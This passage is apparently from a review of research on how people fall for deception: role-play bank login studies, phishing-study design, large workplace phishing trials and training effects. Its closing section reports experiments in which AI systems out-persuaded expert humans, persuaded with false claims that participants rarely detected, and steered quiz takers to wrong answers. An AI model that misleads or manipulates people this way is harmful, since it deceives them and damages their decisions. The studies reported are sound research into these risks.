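But the requests in these experiments gave people little obvious reason to fear a large loss. The students in the phone experiments were in a laboratory at a respected university, where they could reasonably trust that they wouldn't be robbed, and the experimenter returned each phone after five seconds. Most drivers who agree to a police search also lose little except time, because most searches find nothing illegal. People have a much stronger reason to refuse a request to send their savings to a stranger, and they may be better at predicting that they would refuse, so we can't infer from the high rates of compliance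 in the phone experiments how many people would send the money.

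## Role-play and real accounts in a bank login experiment

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether people guard their own passwords more carefully than those of an invented character. They asked bank customers to log in to their bank's website while increasingly obvious signs of an attack appeared on the screen. Some customers used their own accounts and others played a role. Most studies of computer security relied on role-play, which avoids putting anyone's private data at risk, but Schechter and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether role-playing changed how people behaved.

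### The three warnings

The 67 participants had answered flyers that offered $25 and a chance to "help make online banking better", posted on and around the Harvard campus. All regularly used the same bank's website. Ninety-one percent were students, though none studied computer science or engineering. Each sat alone at a laptop in a classroom, where nobody else could see the screen.

Nineteen participants played a doctor doing some banking and logged in to a test account with details from a printed sheet. Another 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions added that the doctor had chosen this bank for its security features and wanted to protect the password. The other 28 used their own accounts and received no hint about security.

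Each participant had five small tasks, such as finding out whether the number of pennies in the account was odd or even. The first two went normally, but during the last three, a program on the laptop altered the bank's pages before they reached the screen. The connection stayed encrypted throughout, because the researchers had decided to deceive participants only by making them seem less safe than they were.

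On the third errand, the lock icon and the "https" in the address bar, which indicate an encrypted connection, were missing.

On the fourth, the participant's site image was also missing. Customers of this bank chose a picture, which the website showed above the password box whenever they logged in. A forged website would not normally have the right picture, so the bank told customers not to enter their passwords unless they saw it. The researchers replaced the picture with a notice saying that the bank was upgrading the feature, and misspelt "maintenance" in it.

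On the fifth task, participants saw a full-page warning copied from Internet Explorer 7 instead of the password page. It said that someone might be trying to fool them or intercept their data, and recommended closing the page. They could still click to continue.

### Who entered their passwords

The table shows how many people entered their passwords after each warning. The totals shrink because when the researchers could not confirm a person's response, they excluded that person from that row and all later ones.

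| Warning | Role-play | Role-play with security hint | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock icon or "https" | 18 of 18 (100%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Site image missing | 18 of 18 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Almost nobody reacted to the first two warnings, so it made little difference whether participants used a real account. As in the restaurant hoaxes, having something to lose helped only the people who noticed the danger.

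The site image may have done some harm. One participant clicked past the full-page warning, saw the right image on the next page and entered his password. Several companies that used site images had told customers that seeing the image meant it was safe to log in.

To compare the groups, Schechter and colleagues scored each person by the number of warnings they ignored before stopping. Someone who stopped at the missing image scored 1, someone who stopped at the full-page warning scored 2, and someone who never stopped scored 3. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks everyone's scores together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. The two role-playing groups combined were less careful than the people using their own accounts (p = 0.037). The role-playing group that received a security hint was also less careful when compared separately (p = 0.038). But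 the difference between the role-playing group without the hint and the people using their own accounts was not significant (p = 0.184).

### Why the role-players took less care

The simplest explanation is that the money at risk in the role-play belonged to the doctor and not to the participants. Schechter and colleagues cite an earlier study by Whalen and Inkpen, in which many participants did not check whether a web page was secure because "it was not their own data". Closing the page would have left the task unfinished in every group, but only the people using their own accounts had money to protect.

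The printed sheet may also have encouraged the role-players to log in. It gave them a password solely for that purpose, so they could easily have seen typing it as part of their instructions.

The security hint did not make people more careful. Those who received it did slightly worse than the other role-players, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.489). Schechter and colleagues suggest that the hint was too subtle, or that the extra paragraph about the doctor made participants feel more like they were playing a part. Reading that the character worried about his password also gave participants no reason to worry themselves.

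A few role-players forgot the instructions and logged in to their own accounts. The researchers still counted them as role-players, which probably made the groups look slightly more alike than they otherwise would have.

### How large the gap is

The fairest test of role-play alone compares only the participants who got no security hint. After the full-page warning, 56% of the 18 role-players entered their passwords, compared with 36% of the 22 people using their own accounts. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for this 19-point difference is wide, running from 11 points lower among role-players to 50 points higher.

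Adding the group with the hint raises the role-players' rate to 63% and the gap to 26 points, with an interval from about 1 to 52. Combining the groups is reasonable if the hint had no effect, and the data are compatible with that. But the paper's main claim, that role-players behaved significantly less securely, depends on including a group whose instructions should have made its members more careful.

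The evidence for a role-play effect also depends on three participants whom Schechter and colleagues left out of the final comparison. All three were using their own accounts and said they had entered their passwords after the full-page warning, but the program on the laptop had recorded no password. If the program's record is correct, 32% of the own-account group entered their passwords, and the evidence becomes stronger. If the participants were right, the figure is 44%, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

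More than half of the participants were also under 22. Older customers with larger savings might be more cautious with their own accounts, which would widen the gap between role-play and real accounts, or they might know less about browser warnings. The experiment is reasonable evidence that role-play made people less careful, but the size of the effect can't be used to correct the results of other role-play studies.

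### Patrick's objection

People using real accounts still face the other pressures of being in a study. Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, praised the experiment but argued that it overestimated how often people would ignore such warnings at home. The participants had come to help improve online banking, and refusing to bank would have made it hard to help. The researchers gave them formal tasks one at a time and declined to answer questions once the tasks had begun. People in that position want to finish, so they may overlook a warning or ignore it to please the researcher. Patrick compared this to Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers also progressed to greater risks in small steps.

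Patrick also worried about who had left the study. The researchers had turned away or lost 21 people before the main tasks, most of them for harmless reasons such as never having used the site image. But three had refused to sign the consent form out of worry about their banking data, and five said they could not remember their login details. He suspected that some of these five had used forgetfulness as a polite excuse. If so, the study had lost up to eight of the people most likely to heed a warning.

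A colleague of Dhamija who had reviewed drafts of the paper replied in a blog post, Marginal Guesswork's *Not The Emperor's New Security Studies* (2007), that someone who doesn't want researchers to see their bank balance may still fail to notice a missing picture. The colleague also pointed out that only three of the 88 people who came forward had objected over privacy, and that people often forget their passwords.

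The numbers mostly support this reply. Patrick cites a survey in which 17% of people had serious concerns about privacy and suggests that the study eliminated this group. But 17% of 88 is about 15 people, so even if all eight were secretly worried, many equally worried people probably stayed. The site image would still look like poor protection even if all eight had used their own accounts and refused as soon as the image disappeared. In that case, 70% of the own-account group would still have entered their passwords without the image, and 27% would have done so after the full-page warning.

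The dropouts could matter more for the comparison between groups. The role-players had their passwords on a printed sheet, so the five participants who said they could not remember theirs presumably came from the own-account group. If some of them were actually avoiding the login out of caution, their absence made that group look more careless than it was, and the true effect of role-play was larger than the paper reported.

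The same is true of some of Patrick's other points. A wish to help the researchers would affect all three groups, so it could make everyone more likely to carry on without creating a difference between the groups. It may have hidden a difference at the second warning, where nearly everyone carried on. Patrick's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that 92% of customers would ignore a missing image at home than against the claim that role-play makes people less careful.

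### Whether they knew they were taking a risk

Patrick also complained that the researchers never confirmed that participants felt they were taking a risk. People often log in to websites that show no special picture, and most have never lost money by doing so. Marginal Guesswork calls this criticism baffling, because a security feature fails if customers don't understand what its absence means.

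Both are right, but about different questions. Customers' failure to understand the picture is the result that matters to a bank deciding whether the picture protects them. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether people will knowingly endanger themselves when a researcher expects it. Most of the own-account group may never have thought they were in danger. If so, the missing picture tested their attention and knowledge more than their obedience. The full-page warning is a better test of obedience because it stated the danger, and most of the own-account group stopped when they saw it.

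Even that comparison has problems. The two earlier warnings may have already made people suspicious, and few of them had seen a page like this because Internet Explorer 7 was not yet on general release. Schechter and colleagues expected that people might learn to click through such pages as they became common. A reader of Patrick's commentary added that the participants seemed to have typed the bank's address themselves, which may have made them feel safer than someone who follows a link in an email.

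Patrick proposed a different experiment in which people would prepare an investment plan. They would have to log in to their bank to list their savings, but would think of this as a minor step. Each person would see only one warning, and a refusal to log in would count as a result rather than a dropout. This should reduce the pressure to log in regardless of the warning, but participants would still be working for a researcher and want to finish the plan.

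### A replication with browser warnings

Sotirakopoulos and colleagues came across the same problem by accident, as they reported in *On the challenges in usable security lab studies* (2011). They were repeating a 2008 Carnegie Mellon University study of how well browser warnings about insecure connections work. To make it more realistic, they let participants use their preferred browser and recruited a more representative group.

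*The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), a short account from their research group, LERSSE, reports that participants behaved very differently in the laboratory from how they said they would in everyday life. The participants attributed the difference to the laboratory and the security it offered. This fits Patrick's view that people take risks in a study because they trust the people running it. It also resembles Orne and Holland's explanation of why Milgram's participants pressed the switches.

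But the only evidence for safer behaviour at home is what the participants said. People in the phone and message experiments greatly overestimated how often they would refuse a request, and someone who has just ignored a security warning in front of a researcher has an extra reason to say he normally wouldn't. The laboratory may have made these people careless, or they may be careless at home too and not know it. To find out which, researchers need to watch how people respond to real warnings on their own computers, as some later did.

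### Telling people what the study is about

Schechter and colleagues did not tell participants the purpose of their experiment, but in many phishing studies participants know from the start that they will be looking for fake emails. Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of this knowledge in *The design of phishing studies*. They gave 117 people a role-play task involving genuine and phishing emails, and told only half of them that the study was about phishing. Those who knew were significantly better at telling the two kinds of email apart.

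*Phishing for the Truth* has the same number of participants and appears to describe the same experiment. It adds that each person dealt with 50 emails, and that the informed group took longer over their decisions and had not simply become more suspicious of everything.

That distinction is important because someone can catch every phishing email by deleting all his mail. Researchers separate suspicion from skill with a measure called d′, which is calculated as

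d′ = z(share of phishing emails flagged) − z(share of genuine emails flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A person who flags 80% of phishing emails and 20% of genuine ones has a d′ of about 1.7. Someone who flags 95% of phishing emails but also half of the genuine ones scores about 1.6. He catches more attacks, but he is no better at recognising them. The informed participants seem to have improved in skill, perhaps because they spent longer examining each email.

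Parsons and colleagues point out that people outside a study rarely get such a reminder just before a phishing email arrives. A study that announces its purpose will therefore tend to make people look harder to fool than they are. Role-play in the bank experiment seems to have made people look easier to fool. Many phishing studies both announce their purpose and use role-play, and nobody can tell from the final rate which error was larger.

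People can still be fooled after being reminded about security. In a study by Wu and colleagues, described by Schechter and colleagues, participants played a personal assistant, were told to protect their employer's passwords and were trained on a toolbar that detects fake websites. They still fell for the fake sites 34% of the time. Parsons and colleagues found that performance varied greatly with the type of sender, so the results of a study with only a few emails may mostly reflect which emails the researchers picked.

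Adding real money to a study can also distort its results. In *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web*, Kelley and Bertenthal (2015) paid 173 people a bonus that shrank the longer they took to judge 16 simulated websites. Participants knew they were supposed to log in to the secure sites and leave the insecure ones. They were poor at telling secure sites from insecure ones (average d′ was 0.41 for missing encryption and 0.34 for false web addresses), and they tended strongly to log in. Even the 32 people who scored highest on a test of technical knowledge judged only 59% of the insecure sites correctly.

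However, the study's real-money incentives favored logging in. Participants lost 20 seconds for leaving a secure site but only 10 for logging in to an insecure one. With eight sites of each kind, someone who logged in to everything would lose 80 seconds, and someone who left everything would lose 160. In real life, a stolen password usually does far more harm than needlessly leaving a secure site, so the incentives pushed people in the wrong direction.

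Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Vision*, argue that researchers should give people a simulated inbox instead of showing them pictures of emails. Their software records which emails people open, which links they hover over or click, and when. This lets researchers measure actions rather than opinions and use real phishing emails safely. The software cannot record what people would do after clicking a link, because the link leads only to an error page. Participants would also have no more to lose than the role-players in the bank experiment.

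### What people say they would do

Some studies measure only what people say they would do, not their behaviour. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, Omer and Pöhn (2026) presented 12 people in Munich with 25 fake messages as screenshots or recordings. Participants pretended to be named Max Mustermann, the German equivalent of John Doe, but otherwise remained themselves. After each message, they answered "Would you respond to the message/call?" and explained why.

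They said yes to 53% of the emails that addressed Max by name, 48% of the general emails, 15% of the pop-ups, 13% of the text messages and 7% of the voice messages. Nine of the 12 said they would respond to the most successful message, a personal email offering early access to an Amazon sale. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 43% to 95%. Omer and Pöhn describe the study as exploratory and acknowledge that the lack of real consequences limits it.

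Some of the study's gaps would remain even with a thousand participants. One person said yes because "I like discounts", which is a normal response to an advertisement but doesn't mean he would have typed his password into a fake website. Another said a warning about her PayPal account would worry her, but she would check the app. The study can't show whether she would follow that sensible plan on a busy day, when the message was one of dozens and nobody was asking for her reasons.

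The voice messages leave out even more. A recording can't answer an objection or wait in silence for a reply, so participants could reject it without the awkwardness of refusing a person. Only four of the 60 answers to these messages were yes. In Bullée's telephone experiment, nearly half of those who recalled no warning installed the caller's software. The stories and participants differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a recording is much easier to resist than a friendly caller.

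A message from a company's finance chief also did badly, getting a yes 13% of the time across the five formats. Omer and Pöhn suggest that its design was unconvincing and people thought some of the channels were inappropriate. It may also have mattered that the finance chief had no power over the participants. Unlike Max Mustermann, an employee who receives the same email from someone who can affect her career has a reason to obey.

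Stated intentions can also exaggerate the danger. In the Munich study, 48% of participants said they would respond to a general email. Schechter and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz sent fake messages to users of an auction website, and only 11% logged in to reply. However, the messages were different, and many recipients may never have read them, whereas participants in Munich had to consider every message they saw.

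Scenario surveys may misjudge who is most at risk as well as the overall rate. In a study summarised by CybSafe, researchers found no correlation between answers to a scenario survey and behaviour in a phishing experiment on an organisation's employees. If that result holds elsewhere, employers can't use such surveys to decide who needs help.

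## Phishing tests on people at work

An employee who gets an unannounced fake phishing email at work has her own account and job to think about, unlike someone role-playing as Max Mustermann. In three trials of such emails, each with more than 12,000 employees, failure rates ranged from under 2% to over 30%, depending mainly on what the email said.

### Eight months at a hospital system

In a trial published in 2025, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed how 19,789 full-time employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California, responded to fake emails that the security team sent in 2023. Each month for eight months, every employee got one of ten different emails, and anyone who clicked on the link failed that test.

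The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked saw a training page about phishing. Those who clicked in the control group saw only an error page that did not mention phishing. Within each group, employees received the emails in one of four orders, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of getting an easier email later.

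| What the email said | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Your Outlook account is suspended | 4,931 | 1.82% |
| Hackers have stolen your password | 12,720 | 1.85% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits is approaching | 14,691 | 7.62% |
| Someone has shared a document with you | 15,683 | 8.99% |
| A doctor has shared a file for urgent review | 18,438 | 9.20% |
| You have a DocuSign document to review | 23,526 | 9.63% |
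| The building evacuation plan has changed | 17,359 | 10.33% |
| You have a speeding fine to pay | 17,676 | 18.60% |
| There is a new dress code | 4,954 | 27.65% |
| The vacation and sick-leave policy has changed | 17,923 | 30.80% |

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once and 25.9% at least twice. If the first test had been the only one, about nine in ten employees would have passed, but roughly half of them failed a later test. Hundreds of people clicked for the first time on the eighth email.

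Some employees were easier to fool than others. On average, people received about 7.5 test emails and clicked on 12.7% of them. If everyone had been equally likely to click, and each click had been independent, about 64% would have clicked at least once and about 1% four times or more. The actual figures were 56% and 3.5%, so the clicks were concentrated in fewer people than expected by chance. Only one person clicked on every test email they received.

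### Why the email matters so much

Employees were randomly assigned to receive the emails in different orders, so the vacation and password emails went to similar groups of people. Recipients of the vacation email were still about 17 times as likely to click, so the difference must be due mostly to the emails.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, tested whether experts can judge in advance how persuasive an email will be. They sent one fake email each to 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Security staff had graded the emails on the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The scale combines the number of visible clues in an email, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious web address, with how closely its subject matches the recipients' usual work. Emails with few clues and a familiar subject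 are the hardest to detect.

The grades predicted click rates reasonably well, with employees clicking on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Yet the grade explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, because most people did not click whatever the grade. Doubling a small risk makes a big difference to a company, even though knowing the grade is little help in predicting what a particular employee will do.

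The San Diego emails were not graded, but the same idea helps explain their results. A notice about vacation policy looks like ordinary office business, and people have a personal reason to read it. A human resources topic is not enough by itself, however, since the email about staff benefits got only a quarter as many clicks as the vacation notice.

Warnings shown with an email also affect how often people click. In a 15-month study, *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) tested 14,733 employees of a large company with eight fake emails each. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32.1% of employees clicked at least once. These figures combine two groups. The two thirds of employees who saw a warning above each fake email that it looked suspicious clicked on about 3.5% of them, while those who saw no warnings clicked on about 10%. The company put the warnings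 only on its fake emails, though, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Warnings that also appeared on genuine emails might work less well.

By comparison, facts about the recipient are of limited use in predicting who will click. In the 15-month study, the youngest employees and those who mostly used a single specialised program were more likely to click, while gender made no difference by itself. *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023) cites a representative British study in which no demographic characteristic or personality trait reliably predicted how well people detected phishing. The San Diego figures show that individuals differ, but employers have no good way to identify the vulnerable ones beforehand.

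No single percentage can therefore describe how susceptible people are to phishing. The San Diego security team could have reported a failure rate of 2% or 31% for the same workforce, depending on which email it sent. A company that sent the vacation notice in January and the password warning in December could appear to have improved greatly, even if its employees were no less susceptible.

### What people were thinking

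To find out why people click on phishing links, Distler observed 14 employees of a European university through a webcam while they worked in their own offices. They had agreed to a study of how people use technology at work. After 55 minutes, each received an email that seemed to come from a professor they worked for, asking them to check whether they could log in to a website. Distler interviewed them five minutes later, and none had guessed that the study was about phishing.

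Four of the 14 clicked. The sample is far too small to estimate how often people click, and Distler does not use it that way. The interviews are more useful. Three of the four said they had reacted automatically, and the recordings showed them responding almost at once. One had been expecting an email about a new website, so the request made immediate sense. Another thought it was an easy favour for her boss and wanted to get it done. The fourth was briefly confused, then assumed the professor wanted her to create a profile on the site.

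The ten who did not click had usually noticed something odd, such as the wrong language for that professor or a full name instead of a nickname. Some wondered why the professor had not walked down the corridor to ask. Most checked the sender's address only after something else had made them suspicious. One knew he was supposed to "hover" over a link but did not know what that meant.

This helps explain why the content of an email has such a large effect. People may know how to inspect a message, but they do so only if something makes them suspicious, and an email that fits their expectations does not. The same may be true of the people who remembered Bullée's leaflet but still installed the caller's software.

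The participants also felt they had something to lose by refusing. All of them found email stressful, and most tried to answer it immediately. One worried about dismissing a real request because it came from an unusual address. Like Hofling's nurses, they had to weigh the risk of obeying an impostor against the risk of ignoring a genuine superior.

The webcam may have increased this pressure, since people who know a researcher is watching them work may want to look prompt and helpful. But the participants were doing their own jobs, and the email used the name of someone they actually answered to, conditions that few laboratory studies can reproduce.

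### The small effect of training

In San Diego, employees in the training groups failed an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group across the ten emails. After adjusting for the email, the month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of failure by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The effect is probably real, but choosing a different email could change the failure rate by almost 30 percentage points.

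The benefit of training also varied between emails. About 1.1% of employees in the training groups clicked on the message about a stolen password, compared with 3.4% of the control group. For the message about vacation policy, the rates were almost the same, at 30.8% and 31.0%. The annual security course, which all employees had to take, made no detectable difference. Employees who had finished it within the past month did about as well as those who were overdue for it.

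One reason for the small effect is that few people studied the material. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but did not complete it. However, people who finish a voluntary lesson may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed the non-interactive lessons showed no advantage, which is some evidence against this explanation. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one may still be more careful.

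The 15-month study found a change in the opposite direction. Of the employees sent to a training page after falling for an email, 801 clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in an equally large group who were not sent there. In a later survey, 43% of the employees who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had stopped a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

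At the financial technology firm, 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's title, *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, overstates this result. The firm had to train most of its staff for legal reasons, so the control group contained only 462 people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 more, which includes a benefit as large as San Diego's.

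Rozema and Davis also report that training seemed to reduce clicks on hard emails and increase them on easier ones. They call this interaction not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. It is weak evidence either way, because splitting 462 people between three levels of difficulty leaves few in each, and a handful of clicks could change the pattern.

A later experiment suggests that training may work mostly as a reminder. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who submitted login details saw a training page. Others got only an email the next morning saying that they had failed and would have to take a course if they failed again. A control group was told nothing.

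Among people who had fallen for at least one email, ten of 127 in the control group submitted details all three times, compared with one of 151 in the training group and two of 136 in the group that got the warning. The warning worked about as well as the training, and those who received it were less likely to click on all three links. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from reminding people of the threat, not from teaching them anything new. This fits Bullée's finding that the effect of a warning seemed to fade within two weeks. But the warning email also went to the employee's manager, so people may have become more careful because they now had something to lose, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the reminder.

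Some employees could win a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a fake email, but this had no visible effect on how often they fell for one.

### From a click to a loss

A click is only the first step of most attacks. In the 15-month study, employees went on to do something dangerous, such as submitting a password, after 73% of their clicks. This share is probably too high because the company could not record people who opened an attachment and did nothing more. It also did not check whether the passwords were real, so an employee who typed nonsense counted as a victim. The San Diego and financial technology trials recorded only clicks. A criminal who gets a real password may still be unable to log in if the account also requires a code or a physical key.

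The fake emails in San Diego were also more likely than real ones to reach an inbox, because the security team set the email filters to let them through. The failure rates therefore apply only to phishing emails that get past the filters. To estimate how often an attack would succeed from the start, a company would also need to know how many such emails its filters stop.

Employees in all these organisations knew that their employer sometimes sent fake phishing emails, though not when. This could make them more cautious, but it could also make them careless, since failing a test does no real harm. Of 25 employees interviewed after the three-email experiment, some thought that mistakes had no consequences, while others thought the tests were real attacks that the IT department had blocked. Distler also cites a concern that staff may click on purpose, out of curiosity or to sabotage a programme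 they dislike. None of the trials measured how common any of this was.

On the other hand, criminals can use emails that an employer would not. Managers at the financial technology firm ruled out very distressing subjects, such as a family emergency. In the 15-month study, the company cancelled a fake message from its chief executive because it confused staff. The large trials also used mass emails with few or no personal details, whereas an attacker can now use AI to tailor each message cheaply. The tests may therefore understate how many people would fall for a determined attacker's email if it got through.

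### One failure among many targets

An attacker often needs only one employee to make a mistake. Suppose he emails 100 people, each of whom has a 2% chance of failing, and that one person's failure does not affect another's. The chance that a given person resists is 0.98, so the chance that all 100 resist is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

A rate of 2% is close to the rates for the two least successful emails in San Diego. If an email were as successful as the vacation notice, the attacker would have to send it to only nine people for a 96% chance of at least one click.

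By the same calculation, training with a modest effect gives an organisation little protection. If it reduced each person's risk by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, the chance of at least one failure among 100 people would fall only from 87% to 84%. To halve the 87% chance, the organisation would have to reduce each person's risk to less than 0.6%.

But real failures are not independent, partly because everyone receives the same email. If half of an attacker's emails are poor and catch 0.5% of recipients, and half are good and catch 3.5%, the average is still 2%. A poor email has a 39% chance of catching at least one of 100 people and a good one has a 97% chance, so the overall chance is 68%, instead of the 87% expected if failures were independent. The expected number of victims per email is still two, but more attacks catch nobody and more catch several people.

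Differences between people don't have this effect when the attacker emails everyone. If ten employees each have a 20% chance of failing and the other 90 never fail, the average is again 2%, but the chance of at least one failure is 89%, slightly higher than before. The chance is lower when all the attempts share something, such as the same email sent to 100 people or the same person emailed eight times. Repeated attempts on the same person are probably why fewer San Diego employees failed at least once than the independent calculation predicts.

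An employee who recognises an attack can also protect others directly, by warning colleagues or reporting the email to the IT department, which can then remove it from other inboxes. In the 15-month study, about 10% of the reports of a fake email came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures, Lain and colleagues estimated that if an attacker emailed 100 people, between eight and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. That seems right for 25 reports but too strong for eight. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance that at least one does is about 93% with 25 reports and 57% with eight.

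A quick report protects only those who have not yet clicked, and an attacker who sees that an email works can send it to more people. The company would therefore benefit most from hearing from its first victims, but they often keep quiet. In the 15-month study, only 6% of the untrained employees who had done something dangerous reported the email immediately afterwards. Seven of Distler's 14 participants reported the professor's email, and some of them told colleagues straight away. None of the four who had clicked told anyone. One of them considered using the report button, but decided that reporting the email after clicking the link would look guilty.

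## Persuasion by conversational AI, in studies and in the field

A conversational AI system can answer objections and adapt its case for as long as the other person keeps replying, whereas a phishing email is a single message that most recipients ignore. Most tests of conversational AI's persuasiveness have been online studies in which participants give their own opinions and sometimes decide what to do with small amounts of real money.

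### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The effects in the table are differences from the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

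The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, talented amateurs, canvassers and elite debaters. The researchers found the amateurs through a three-week tournament, inviting roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The best persuaders in each skilled group could win up to £1,000.

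| Persuaders | Number | Effect on attitude | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 or 14 points. No individual human reliably did better than the AI's average.

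For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they improved on their earlier results by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

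### Speed and length

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested a version of the AI that wrote about as briefly and slowly as a debater. This version had no measurable lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

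This suggests that the AI won by supplying more material rather than by phrasing it better. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims were generally more persuasive. However, the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show why extra claims help. Making more claims raises the chance of including an argument that appeals to a particular person, but people may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

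Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants whose conversation partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

The rules of the chat also favoured fast writers, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. They might have done better with ready-made answers, or if they could have used their voices and faces. The experiments show that AI is the stronger persuader in typed conversations between strangers, which is the setting most favourable to it.

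### Donations from a £1 bonus

In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to an AI and others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Everyone then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity.

People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0). Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's effect was about three times as large, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers is wide.

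This multiple compares the increases over the control group, not the total amounts given. If the control group had given 30 pence each, for example, the AI group would have given about 51 pence and the canvassers' group about 37, so the AI would have raised only 1.4 times as much as the canvassers.

Participants could keep the pound, but the researchers had given it to them as part of their payment for the study. They knew they were taking part in research, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The firm's real fundraising for Save the Children brought in £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and giving that much from a bank account is a different decision from giving up part of an unexpected pound.

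Participants in the petition studies described in the first section faced a different kind of burden. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their real name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign. In the second of these studies, a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause before the conversation. The AI mostly got people to act on a view they already held, which is easier than getting them to act against their interests or instructions.

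### When a wrong answer costs money

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, gave participants a financial reason to resist bad advice. They recruited 1,242 Americans, some as quiz takers and the rest as persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions. One was which civilisation had no written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh", which the researchers had invented.

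Some quiz takers worked alone. Others discussed each question by text with a partner, either a human or an AI, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. For questions about future events, partners argued for or against a recent trend. The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when steered right | Correct answers when steered wrong |
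|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| AI | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% right. A misleading AI lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and a misleading human by about eight. Schoenegger and colleagues also report that quiz takers went along with 45.7% of the AI's misleading attempts, but that figure overstates the AI's influence because people working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time.

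The AI persuaded quiz takers even though about 91% of those paired with it recognised it as an AI and they had been warned that advice might be unhelpful. Its lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. People may have grown warier with practice, or more tired of reading its messages.

Participants had little money at stake on each answer. The researchers paid everyone £5 and gave a further £10 to the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner. About 700 people had one, so roughly one in 14 won, and a single mistake only reduced someone's chance of a prize. This is still better evidence of persuasion than an opinion rating, because someone who gave the AI's answer to be polite risked missing out on the £10. But it doesn't show how the same people would respond with their savings at risk. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet,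 which its developer has since replaced several times, so the figures don't measure what current systems can do.

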